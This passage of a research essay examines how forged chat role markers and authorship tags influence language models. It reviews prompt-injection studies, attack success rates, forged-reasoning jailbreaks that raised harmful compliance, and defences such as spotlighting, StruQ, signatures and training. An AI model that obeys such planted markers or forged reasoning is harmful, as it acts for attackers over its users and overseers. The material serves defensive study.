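| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58 points |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60 points |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 59 points |
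| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8 points |

The extra tokens made almost no difference. The gap for data stealing was 39 to 66 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS, and about zero on Qwen3-8B.

On Llama, markers split into subwords worked less often than plain labels, but on Qwen3-8B they worked almost four times as often. When the researchers capitalized the first letter of each split marker, which left its length and token count unchanged, success fell by another 39 points on Qwen3-8B but changed by less than 10 points on the other models. So Qwen3-8B apparently recognizes the exact spelling of its own markers even when they are split. Perhaps it learned the spelling from web pages about chat formats, though the experiment doesn't test this.

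The wording of the forged messages matters too, at least on Qwen3-8B. Zhan and colleagues tried two other blocks of forged messages. One succeeded about 94% of the time with or without the reserved ids. For the other, the success rates with and without the ids differed by 19 points. On Llama, the difference was 55 to 62 points for all three blocks.

The gap is smaller in AgentDojo, a benchmark with longer tasks that counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries it out. It was 10 points on Qwen3-8B and 7 on the larger Qwen3-32B, over 409 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. On a set of banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced the attack success rate on Llama from 22.5% to 6.7%.

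### What the reserved id contributes

A token id only selects a learned vector, so Zhan and colleagues also tested the vectors directly. They kept every token in place and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. On Llama, using the average of the vectors for the marker's subwords lowered the success rate from 98.2% to 58.4%. Using the vector of a different reserved token, one that normally marks a tool call, lowered it only to 96.1%. On Qwen3-8B, the average lowered the rate from 84.1% to 76.9%, and the vector of another reserved token raised it slightly, to 86.9%.

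The effect therefore doesn't depend on one id. Reserved vectors seem to share something that marks the start of a new message for the model, and averaging the subwords doesn't reproduce it. But ordinary tokens can sometimes work in place of reserved ones, so blocking reserved ids helps less against a determined attacker than the identity gap suggests.

The model seems to learn this signal mostly when it is trained as a chatbot. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after that training. Models without chat training don't stop at the end of a message, so counting their tool calls wouldn't work. Instead, the researchers wrote the beginning of a tool call for the model and compared its scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool:

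| Model | Identity gap in scores before chat training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

These are differences in log-odds, so a gap of 0.68 means the reserved ids roughly double the odds of the attacker's tool against the user's. A gap of 7.82 multiplies them by about 2,500. Before chat training, the reserved ids had no clear advantage over the subwords in any of the models, and in two the subwords had the stronger effect.

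Reasoning can make up for a missing reserved id. Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, success with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while success with reserved ids rose slightly. The gap between the two grew from 8 points to 50. Most of the new failures were replies with no tool call.

Their explanation is that a reserved marker appears only at real message boundaries during chat training, so its vector becomes a direct signal that a new message has started. When a lookalike is split into subwords, the model has to infer the boundary from the text, often by reasoning about it. This seems plausible, and it means that a reasoning model may follow a lookalike that it would ignore if it answered immediately.

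### When the appearance is enough

Yang and colleagues got a very different result. They gave five open models simple tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and added an instruction to the text telling the model to print a certain string. The system message described the task and nothing else. These are the average success rates:

| What came before the planted instruction | Success |
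|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% |
| Misspelled copies of the role markers | 93.0% |
| The exact markers as subwords | 92.8% |
| The exact markers as reserved ids | 99.9% |

Text that looked like a message boundary added about 30 points, and the reserved ids added only 7 more. The misspelled copies worked as well as the exact spelling, so these models seem to respond to the general shape of a boundary.

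However, the average difference of 7 points mostly reflects a ceiling effect, because four of the five models already obeyed at least 98% of the time with subwords, leaving little room for improvement with reserved ids. On the fifth, Ministral-3-8B, success was 67.2% with subwords and 100% with reserved ids. Reserved ids showed no advantage when the planted instruction was worded differently, with success averaging 92.0% for subwords and 90.8% for reserved ids.

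Yang and colleagues then added a warning to the system message, saying that the user message is data and that the model should ignore any instruction in it:

| Model | No warning, subwords | No warning, reserved ids | Warning, subwords | Warning, reserved ids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.7% | 100% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 67.2% | 100% | 23.3% | 99.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 98.0% | 100% | 41.2% | 45.9% |
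| Gemma-4-31B | 99.0% | 99.7% | 2.4% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.3% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped almost all planted instructions without markers, which succeeded 4.1% and 0.0% of the time, but it did almost nothing against forged markers with reserved ids. Blocking the ids therefore made a large difference on these two models. It mattered little on the other three, because Gemma already resisted nearly all the attacks, GPT-OSS resisted none, and Qwen responded about equally to both encodings.

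Forged tool results, like forged user messages, worked much more often with reserved ids. Even with no warning, Qwen accepted them 66.2% of the time with reserved ids and 14.5% without.

### A case where blocking the id backfired

When the forged markers opened a system message, blocking the reserved ids raised the average attack success rate from 46.9% to 68.0%. The rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama and from 8.8% to 51.7% on Gemma, but fell from 100% to 71.3% on Qwen. Filters that deleted, masked or escaped the markers also raised the average, to between 60% and 65%, so the problem isn't specific to one defence.

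Yang and colleagues point out that without the ids, the forged text stays inside the message that the model is answering. With the ids, the planted instruction becomes part of an earlier system message, followed by an empty user message. Some models may have been less likely to act on the instruction simply because of its position.

It's still a bad idea to let outsiders insert reserved ids, but blocking an id doesn't always weaken its effect, because the leftover text can also influence the model. For example, a web page with a blocked human-author tag still contains the words "author" and "human" in an odd technical format, which the model might take as a sign that the page is about AI-written text or came from an AI dataset.

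### Why the experiments disagree

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. Ceiling effects can't either, because Llama's rate of following the planted instruction had room to rise in both studies. Adding forged markers in subwords lowered that rate from about half to 39.7% in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, but raised it from 63% to 99.7% in Yang and colleagues'.

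The tasks differ in at least two ways that could matter. Zhan and colleagues asked for a harmful tool call, while Yang and colleagues asked for a harmless string. One study put the forged text in a tool result, and the other put it in the user's own message, which normally has more authority. Nobody seems to have varied these one at a time. The results with the warning suggest that the id matters most when the model has some reason to refuse and the text alone isn't convincing enough.

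An earlier study by Deng and colleagues found no effect from splitting the markers into single characters. On Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues got nearly the same result when they measured this probability on their own cases. But when they let the model respond freely, the same splitting reduced successful attacks by 54 points.

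They explain this as a ceiling, since a probability that starts above 99% has little room to fall. On Llama, where there was more room, the same measurement dropped from 95.5% to 55.7%. Another reason may be that the measurement supplies the beginning of a tool call and only checks which tool the model would name, so it misses every case where the model would have called no tool.

Even a real role marker doesn't guarantee that the model will give its contents more weight. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models conflicting instructions. In tasks about calling tools and writing files, every model followed a policy less often when it came first in the real system message (or the developer message, for some models) than when the same text came first in a user message with a label saying that it came from the operator. The differences ranged from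 6 to 49 points. This is a reason not to assume that reserved tokens outrank words, though it isn't an identity gap, because both versions used genuine markers.

### Lookalikes on stronger models

The models in these experiments are mostly small. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested larger commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. They put forged markers into tool results as plain text, so none of the attacker's text reached the model as a reserved id. The forged text imitated both the markers and the sort of request a user would make.

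In the paper's own set of simple agent tasks, five of six models followed the fake user at least 98.5% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time. In AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8% of the fake user's requests and 49.8% of the same requests when a real user made them. Claude Opus 5 resisted the attack when tool results were in AgentDojo's default format, but not when they were in another common format.

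Edelman and colleagues couldn't insert real reserved ids for comparison, so they couldn't measure an identity gap. Their results do show that appearance and content together can be enough for a lookalike tag to work, even on models far more capable than Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the effect may come from the content alone, since *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models also infer roles from style.

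This is surprising because the correct rule is so simple: find the latest reserved marker and read the role name after it. Edelman and colleagues explain why training may not teach it, using a tiny network that they designed by hand. The network looks for role names that follow the start of a message, and its signal for a start is

start signal = real marker just before + η × fake marker just before

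Each "marker" term is about 1 if that kind of marker is present and 0 otherwise. The number η sets how much fake markers count. If η is 0, they have no effect, and if it is 1, they count as much as real markers. Normal chat training data has no fake markers, so the second term is always zero. Every value of η therefore gives the same predictions and loss, and training does not push η toward 0.

Training on examples with forged markers can teach a model not to be fooled by them. Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to say whether a passage came from a tool. Before this training, it got every case with forged markers wrong. After training on some styles of forged marker, it got every case right, including styles it had never seen and Qwen's own format. When it was trained only on misleading content, without forged markers, it still scored 0% on Qwen's own format.

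### How far this carries over to authorship tags

No experiment has measured an identity gap for an authorship tag, and there are reasons to expect both a larger and a smaller one.

A model would normally learn an authorship tag throughout pretraining, whereas many models are first trained on their role markers much later. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes writing the conversations in the model's pretraining data with plain "User:" and "Assistant:" lines and using the reserved markers only in later chat training. A model trained this way learns how conversations work from plain text, then learns that the reserved markers mean the same thing, which may be one reason lookalikes work so well. But developers can also use a reserved token from the start, as the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes for a token that separates messages.

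An authorship tag used in this way would have a well-trained vector, but the same string written as ordinary text might never appear in the training data. The subwords that spell it out would then carry only the meaning of the words in it, plus whatever the angle brackets suggest. This makes a large identity gap more likely. A developer could probably widen the gap by giving the tag a meaningless name instead of one like "author_human".

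Zhan and colleagues' base models had no preference for reserved markers, so a well-trained model doesn't favour them without examples that use them consistently. Pretraining data also contains many bylines and other plain-text information about authors, so ordinary words may have a similar effect to the tag, as "quarantine mode" did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well words can replace a learned token. The researchers froze a small chat model and trained new tokens for seven properties of an answer, such as being short, flattering or wrong. On average, a new token closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples. A description of the token in the model's own words closed 83%, and the best single-word synonym closed 39%. For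 one property, using the word "like" very often, the token worked fully but the description closed only 32% of the gap.

Human authorship is easy to name but hard to describe in detail, so words might reproduce only the obvious parts of a tag's effect. However, all of these words were in a request the model was supposed to follow. They would probably have less influence in the middle of a web page.

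Role markers and authorship tags also serve different purposes. A forged role marker works by getting the model to accept an instruction, but a forged authorship tag may come without one. The warning to ignore instructions in the data, which made reserved ids so important for Llama, might therefore do nothing against a fake authorship tag. The vector test may not apply to authorship tags either. Another reserved token could replace a role marker because the role name still appeared next to it in ordinary text, but an authorship tag's vector has to identify the author by itself.

 

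To measure the identity gap of an authorship tag, a developer could take a web page, put the AI tag in the middle of it, and check how much more probable a known AI-written continuation becomes:

effect of the tag = log p(continuation | page with the tag) − log p(continuation | page without it)

The developer would do this once with the reserved id and once with the same characters as subwords, adding extra tokens elsewhere as Zhan and colleagues did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effect on a 200-token continuation is 20 with the id and 5 with the subwords. Blocking the id would remove three quarters of the effect, but the remaining 5 would still make the AI-written continuation about 148 times as probable as before. A lookalike can therefore have a strong effect even when the identity gap is large.

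If the leftover effect is too large, the method that worked for role markers is worth trying. The developer could add training documents that quote the AI tag as ordinary text under a real human tag, and others that quote the human tag under a real AI tag. Unlike normal training data, these documents would favor η = 0, because the model would lower its loss by ignoring the quoted tags.

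## Can a plain-text header be protected, alone or inside reserved delimiters?

A developer can keep a reserved tag out of other people's text by checking token ids, but this doesn't work for a plain-text header such as "Author: AI", which is made of ordinary tokens. The header has the same ids whether it comes from the developer's template or a stranger's web page, so no tokenizer setting can separate the two.

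Escaping doesn't protect plain-text headers either. Rashidi put instructions after forged role markers in documents that a template inserted into a prompt. With Llama 3 markers, escaping lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o mini from 56% to 12%. With the plain labels "Human:" and "Assistant:", the rate was 100% with or without escaping, because these labels contain no characters that escaping changes.

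A filter that deleted the header's words from outside text would damage many legitimate documents, because news articles have bylines, bibliographies list authors, and many pages quote web addresses. Filtering rare reserved strings has already ruined models' answers about text that contained them, and bylines appear in far more documents. The filter would also miss many variants of the header, because a model may respond to phrases like "Penned by an AI" and no list covers them all.

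### Putting the header in a fixed place

A developer can always put the header on the first line and hope that the model learns to rely only on a header there. This takes no extra work, but the protection depends entirely on what the model learns. Ordinary training also encourages it to rely on bylines inside web pages, because they are common and mostly true and so help it predict text. No experiment seems to have measured how much a fixed position protects an authorship header.

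The first line is also hard to define in a prompt with several documents. If the research tool places three web pages one after another, one of them can contain a row of dashes followed by what looks like a fourth page with its own header.

A reserved start-of-document token removes this ambiguity. Fan and colleagues began every training document with such a token, and Meta's documentation for its open model, *Llama 3.1*, lists one for the start of the prompt. If the software keeps the token's id out of outside text, text from a web page can't start a new document. The model still has to learn that a header counts only directly after the token. Both examples show that using such a token is practical, but they don't show that forged headers elsewhere lose their effect.

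The start token also protects only the beginning of the header. If the tool doesn't know who wrote a page and adds no header, the page's first line comes directly after the token, where a header would be. If that line is "Author: human", it looks like a real header. Even when the tool adds a header, a page that opens with "Author: AI" seems to add a second line to it. Always writing a header, with "unknown" where necessary, would solve the first problem but not the second.

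### Marking the outside text

A developer can also leave the header alone and mark everything that comes from outside. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to do this, each with an explanation in the system prompt:

- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** replaces every space in the text with a symbol, as in "Repairs^took^three^weeks".
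- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" tested delimiting, datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents with planted instructions to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarized the documents with no defense, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking lowered it to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to 0.0%. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 handled encoded text well.

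Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because anyone who learns the closing symbol can type it and appear to end the outside text. Delimiting is still a standard comparison, for example in *RAISED* (2026). Datamarking is harder to escape because the software spreads marks through the whole text and an attacker can't remove them. An attack written without spaces would avoid the marks, so Hines and colleagues suggest marking random positions instead. They also suggest using a new random marker for every request. If the marker is five characters from a set of 30, an attacker would have about one chance in 24 million of guessing it.

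The choice of code also matters. The cipher ROT13 shifts every letter by 13 places, so a page containing "Nhgube: NV" would reach the model as "Author: AI".

The software adds the marks, but the model has to act on them, and it isn't clear why they work. Google's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes inserting a marker every eight characters. Google found that this helped mainly by breaking up the usual tokens of attack phrases, and expected it to work poorly for attacks in some languages. If that explanation is right, marks inside words might also weaken a forged "Author: AI", but this is a guess.

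Spotlighting suits a chatbot that answers questions about a page better than a model that continues the page. A model continuing "Repairs^took^three" would probably keep writing carets. A model trained only on documents also might not follow the explanation in the system prompt.

### Training the model to respect the boundary

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines software with training. In its system of structured queries, the developer supplies the instruction and the data separately. A program repeatedly deletes the reserved delimiters' strings from the data until none are left, then assembles the prompt with those delimiters.

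They trained two models with 7 billion parameters to follow only the real instruction. About half of the training examples were ordinary. In the rest, the data contained an extra instruction, sometimes after fake delimiters and a fake answer, and the correct response ignored it. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
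|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| The same with slightly altered delimiters (best version) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Attacks written by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Attacks optimized with access to the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

So the method stops handwritten forgeries, including near misses that the filter lets through, but not a determined attacker with a copy of the model. Surrounding the data with quotation marks, without any training, lowered the success rate of the first attack on Llama only from 96% to 85%. This is much less encouraging than Hines and colleagues' result for delimiting, which suggests that how well marking works without training depends heavily on the model and the attack.

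The kind of training also matters. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only to reject requests with wrong delimiters, the strongest of six simple attacks succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 41% on an undefended model. So a developer who adds forged authorship headers to the training data should probably train the model to continue correctly under the genuine header rather than to refuse.

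### Secret codes and signatures

A header could include a secret code that changes with every request, as in "Author 7Q4K: human". The system prompt would contain the code, and the model would have to ignore headers without it.

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) generates five new secret tags for each request. One marks the user's instruction, one marks the outside text, and the other three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its answers to anyone else. The model responds to every instruction it finds, and a simple program passes on only the text tagged as its answer to the user. This reduced attack success to nearly 0% on GPT-3.5, even when attackers knew everything about the method except the tags.

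The model sorts the answers and the program checks the tags, but this method doesn't carry over well to authorship. A planted instruction gets a separate answer that the program can discard, but a forged authorship header changes the character of the only answer, so the model alone would have to notice that the code was missing. Wang and colleagues also point out that random tags don't stop text that tells the model to ignore the rules.

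A digital signature doesn't require a secret in the prompt. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, wraps each part of a prompt in a readable label with its type, trust rating, source and time. The source field is close to an authorship header. Each label also carries a signature:

signature = Sign(private key, H(text and label))

H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. If someone changes "human" to "AI" in the label, or changes a single letter in the text, that number changes, so the signature no longer matches. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

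A language model can't reliably verify a signature itself. It would have to carry out thousands of exact steps on the characters of the text, which it receives as tokens, and a single wrong bit would spoil the result. A valid signature is 88 random-looking characters, and an invented one can look the same. A model with a code tool could run the check, but by then it would already have read any forged header, which may have influenced it. Software therefore has to verify the signature before the label enters the model's prompt. In Peh's system, a separate gateway does this and rejects the whole prompt if any signature is wrong.

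Peh tested one forged label, and the gateway caught it. In the main experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labels reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 86.7% to 0% over 300 attempts. This is weak evidence for signatures, because none of those attacks forged a label. It isn't strong evidence for labels either, because only the labelled prompts included explicit rules against obeying untrusted text. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a warning alone stopped almost all unmarked instructions on two models.

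The gateway can only check what its software recognizes as a label. A misspelled label would pass as ordinary text, and the model might still respond to it, as undefended models did to StruQ's altered delimiters. A harmless page that quotes an old label could also cause the gateway to block the whole prompt.

A signature also doesn't make the label true. Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?* that a valid signature doesn't establish that the recorded history of a text is correct or complete. If a newspaper signs the label "written by a person", the developer learns only that the newspaper vouches for it, which may be good enough.

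### Readable words between reserved tokens

The most promising design puts a readable header between two reserved tokens. Here, square brackets stand for reserved tokens:

[start] [open] Author: retired structural engineer [close] The footbridge reopened on Tuesday. …

The software encodes the page so that its text can't produce any of the three reserved ids. A forger then has these options:

| What the page contains | What the model receives | What is left for training to do |
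|---|---|---|
| "Author: AI" as its first line | Ordinary words after the closing token | Teach the model that the header has ended |
| "Author: AI" further down | Ordinary words in the text | Teach the model that only the slot counts |
| The opening token's string, then "Author: AI" | A lookalike made of subwords | Teach the model to ignore lookalikes |

When reserved tokens mark the start and end of a plain-text header, outsiders can't open a second one. The header itself is in ordinary words, so a developer can try a description that no training header contained, as Gao and colleagues did with invented web addresses.

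Chat formats already put plain-text headers inside reserved delimiters. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that in Llama 3, two reserved tokens enclose the word "system", "user" or "assistant". With Llama 3.1, Meta added a fourth word, "ipython", for tool output, inside the same tokens. Meta later renamed the two tokens for Llama 4, but its template still uses "ipython". The slot can therefore take new words, but a model may need training to understand them. Meta introduced "ipython" with a new model, and few readers would guess that the word covers every kind of tool.

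OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a format called Harmony. In an example from OpenAI, each message opens with a reserved token, followed by a readable role such as "developer", and another reserved token separates this header from the message. OpenAI's published code for the format divides a header into author, recipient, channel and content type.

Tool names also go in the header. According to vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.utils.harmony_render*, the header of a tool's result begins with "functions." and the tool's name. When the model calls a tool, it writes a recipient such as "to=functions.get_current_weather", as OpenAI's guide on Hugging Face explains. Developers can choose these names long after training, so the header often contains words the model never saw there. The documentation doesn't measure how much a new name affects the model.

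### What experiments have tested

Chen and colleagues compared different mixtures of reserved tokens and ordinary text in StruQ's delimiters, which consist of hash marks, a role word and a colon. They used the same training and filtering each time. Usefulness is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of a reference model:

| Hash marks | Role word | Colon | Usefulness | Strongest forgery |
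|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | Text | 66.0% | 1% |
| Text | Reserved | Text | 62.6% | 1% |
| Reserved | Text | Text | 60.2% | 1% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Text | 64.0% | 1% |
| Reserved | Reserved | Reserved | 67.6% | 1% |

The third row, which puts a reserved mark before a readable word, is the closest to the combined design. It was as secure as the others but the least useful, possibly because the model was trained on its new tokens only during a short fine-tuning run. The mixed rows show no clear pattern.

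Chen and colleagues credit the reserved tokens for StruQ's resistance to altered delimiters, but text-only delimiters did just as well here. With the right training, text-only delimiters can apparently be quite secure against simple forgeries if a filter protects the punctuation around them. The filter deleted every pair of hash marks, which damages Markdown headings but leaves the words intact. A developer could similarly protect an authorship header by filtering an unusual pair of symbols and letting bylines through.

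The experiment used only three role words, all seen in training, so it didn't test new ones. A protected slot also doesn't prevent forgery by itself. Llama-3.1-8B puts readable role words between reserved tokens, but Zhan and colleagues' forged markers often worked on it even without the reserved ids.

Fan and colleagues used almost exactly the layout described here for source metadata, with a start token followed by a web address, quality score or topic between two reserved tokens. They measured how efficiently the models learned and what their activations encoded, but didn't test whether anyone could forge the metadata. Including both an address and a detailed quality score sped up early learning, but the final result was about the same as without metadata. Adding a date and a profession to an authorship header therefore may not make it work better.

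Existing studies have tested the layout with source metadata and its resistance to forgery with role markers. So far, we can only infer from those results that the layout would protect an authorship header or make a new description of an author work well.

The slot also needs protection from untrusted text that the developer's own software puts into it. If the research tool copies each page's byline into the header, the page's owner can change the byline to "Ana Ruiz. An AI wrote everything below", and those words enter the trusted header without any forged token. Harmony has a similar weakness if a developer lets strangers name the tools. The software could accept only values from a fixed list, which gives up much of the flexibility of readable words, or copy a byline only after verifying the signature of a publisher the developer trusts.

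## Can the text itself override an honest tag?

In principle, the text can override an honest tag. Suppose nobody forges anything and the only tag in the prompt is the developer's, which marks the author as human. The text and the tag are both evidence about the author, so if the text looks enough like an AI's work, a model that predicts well should continue it as an AI would.

### Weighing the tag against the text

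The weighted average for Wikipedia and Reddit in the first section has the same form for any set of authors:

p(next | context) = sum over authors of p(next | context, author) × p(author | context)

Castillo and colleagues drop the last factor once the model receives the source as an input, which is correct only if the tag is never wrong. If it can be wrong, the model has to estimate the author from the tag and the text together.

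Bayes' rule gives the estimate. For a document with the human tag,

odds of an AI author = (AI share under the tag ÷ human share under the tag) × (p(text | AI) ÷ p(text | human))

The first ratio depends on how many training documents had the wrong label. The second measures how much better the text fits an AI author than a human one. This version assumes that mislabelled documents read like other documents by the same kind of author.

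Suppose AI systems wrote 5% of the documents tagged as human, and an AI would be 100 times as likely as a human to write the text in question. The odds of an AI author are then 5/95 × 100, or about 5.3 to 1, so the probability is 84% despite the tag. If only 0.1% of the documents were mislabelled, the odds would be 1/999 × 100, and the probability about 9%. These probabilities stay the same even if the developer tags every prompt honestly, because the model learned from the training documents how much weight to give the tag.

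The share of AI documents under the human tag also grows as AI text becomes more common, which makes the tag less reliable even if the labelling process stays the same. If one AI document in a hundred gets the human tag by mistake, AI text makes up about 0.01% of the documents under that tag when AI systems wrote 1% of the collection, and about 1% when they wrote half of it.

Longer texts can provide more evidence. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each token is 2% more probable from an AI author. The probability of an AI author under the human tag then rises like this:

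| Length of the text | 5% mislabelled | 0.1% mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 28% | 0.7% |
| 200 tokens | 73% | 5% |
| 300 tokens | 95% | 28% |
| 400 tokens | 99% | 73% |
| 500 tokens | 99.9% | 95% |

Making the labels fifty times as accurate delays the point where the text overrides them by only about 200 tokens. Real evidence builds up less evenly because an author's habits repeat, but better labels would still add less protection than one might expect.

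*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports a similar S-shaped curve in real models. The models switched to a persona quite suddenly as the number of examples of it in the prompt grew. Steering the models by adding a vector to their activations changed how many examples the switch took. A tag would presumably do the same.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within a simplified framework, that if a model gives a behaviour a non-zero probability, some prompt can trigger it, and that the probability of success rises with the prompt's length. This suggests that text could override an honest human tag, since a few AI-written documents mislabelled as human in the training data would give continuing as an AI a non-zero probability under that tag.

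Text that somebody else supplies, such as a draft that a user pastes in, shifts the model's estimate of the author more than text the model writes itself. If the model picks each token with exactly the probability it predicts, its own text doesn't shift that estimate on average. With 5% mislabelled documents and an empty prompt, about one continuation in twenty would turn out AI-like.

This applies equally to reserved tags and plain-text headers, so the reliability of the labels in training matters more here than their format. Format can still affect reliability indirectly, because if a plain-text header looks just like the unchecked bylines on ordinary web pages, the model may learn an average of the error rates for headers and bylines. A reserved tag avoids this because it appears only where the developer put it.

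### When style and role markers disagree

No experiment has paired an honest authorship tag with a misleading text, but Ye and colleagues did something similar with role markers. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. For training, they put the same 250 passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for each role, such as user, tool or the model's own reasoning. Since the passages were identical across roles, the probes could learn to distinguish the roles only from the markers' effect on the activations.

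They then applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. This average was 83% without any markers and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers. In the last case, the probe assigned the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text.

They repeated the test with 200 conversations on each of four models, this time putting everything inside tool markers. The table shows the probability that the probe gave to a text's original role:

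| Model | User messages, correct markers | User messages, tool markers | Assistant answers, correct markers | Assistant answers, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

If the markers alone determined the probes' output, the figures under tool markers would be close to zero. The experiment is fairly close to an authorship test, because people had written the user messages and each model had written its own answers. But the user messages were also mostly questions or requests, and the probes may have responded to that difference in purpose.

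The effect also shows in models' behavior. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, written in the style of the model's own, to 313 harmful requests, and the models complied 61% of the time on average. When another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose but kept the argument, compliance fell to 10%. Absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing only the phrase "The user" lowered compliance from 61% to 42%.

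The probe readings for forged reasoning started low and climbed as the text went on, as one would expect if evidence accumulates. Ye and colleagues also found that text registers less as a system message the further it is from the start of the prompt, and that inserting system markers made no difference. An authorship tag at the start of a long document might lose influence in the same way.

The models may still keep track of the markers despite these results. A probe measures one pattern in the activations, and style could dominate that pattern while the true role remains available elsewhere. The readings also detect prompt injection only imperfectly. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the method for this purpose in newer Qwen and Gemma models and got exploratory scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

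Models also differ in how much they rely on style, so "style dominates" is too strong as a general rule. Edelman and colleagues merged several real messages into one and asked models whether a passage from the middle came from a tool. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong, though forged markers did fool it. Misleading content fooled GPT-5.4 more often than forged markers did.

Training can also reduce the reliance on style. After Edelman and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on some kinds of misleading content, it did very well on kinds that weren't in the training data. Training it against forged markers gave no protection against misleading content. So training documents that quote fake authorship tags may help against lookalikes, but they probably wouldn't stop a text's style from overriding a real tag.

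### Labels matter more when the text is neutral

In other experiments, labels had large effects. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and asked them to check the work so far. The models often failed to point out the error when it was in their own reasoning. When the researchers presented exactly the same claim as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory, the share of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the arithmetic errors in its own reasoning, but flagged them 86.7% of the time when they were presented as a memory.

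Each condition had only 30 cases, and the relabelled versions repeated the claim, which makes it easier to notice. In another test on one model, the researchers attributed part of the improvement to the separate block around the claim and part to the role.

Plain-text labels can have just as strong an effect. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 adopted an answer supplied in the prompt 95.6% of the time when the answer was labeled "Instruction:" and 11.4% when it was labeled "Example:". The effect was much weaker on mathematics problems the model had to work out.

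A short sum or a bare answer contains almost no clues about its source, so the second ratio in the formula is close to 1 and the result depends mostly on the label. Forged reasoning contains many more clues. This difference may explain why some experiments find that models ignore labels and others find that models depend on them, though the tasks also differ in other ways. It also suggests that authorship tags will work best on short or nondescript openings and worst on long texts with a distinctive style.

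### How well can models recognize AI-written text?

The strongest models are now very good at telling whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. On 36,427 documents from 24 collections, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about the prose 94–95% of the time, averaged over four combinations of human and AI work. They did worst on human writing that an AI had rewritten or polished.

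This ability is recent. On a smaller sample, accuracy on prose was 55% for GPT-4o in 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The models rarely labeled human writing as AI-written. Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents.

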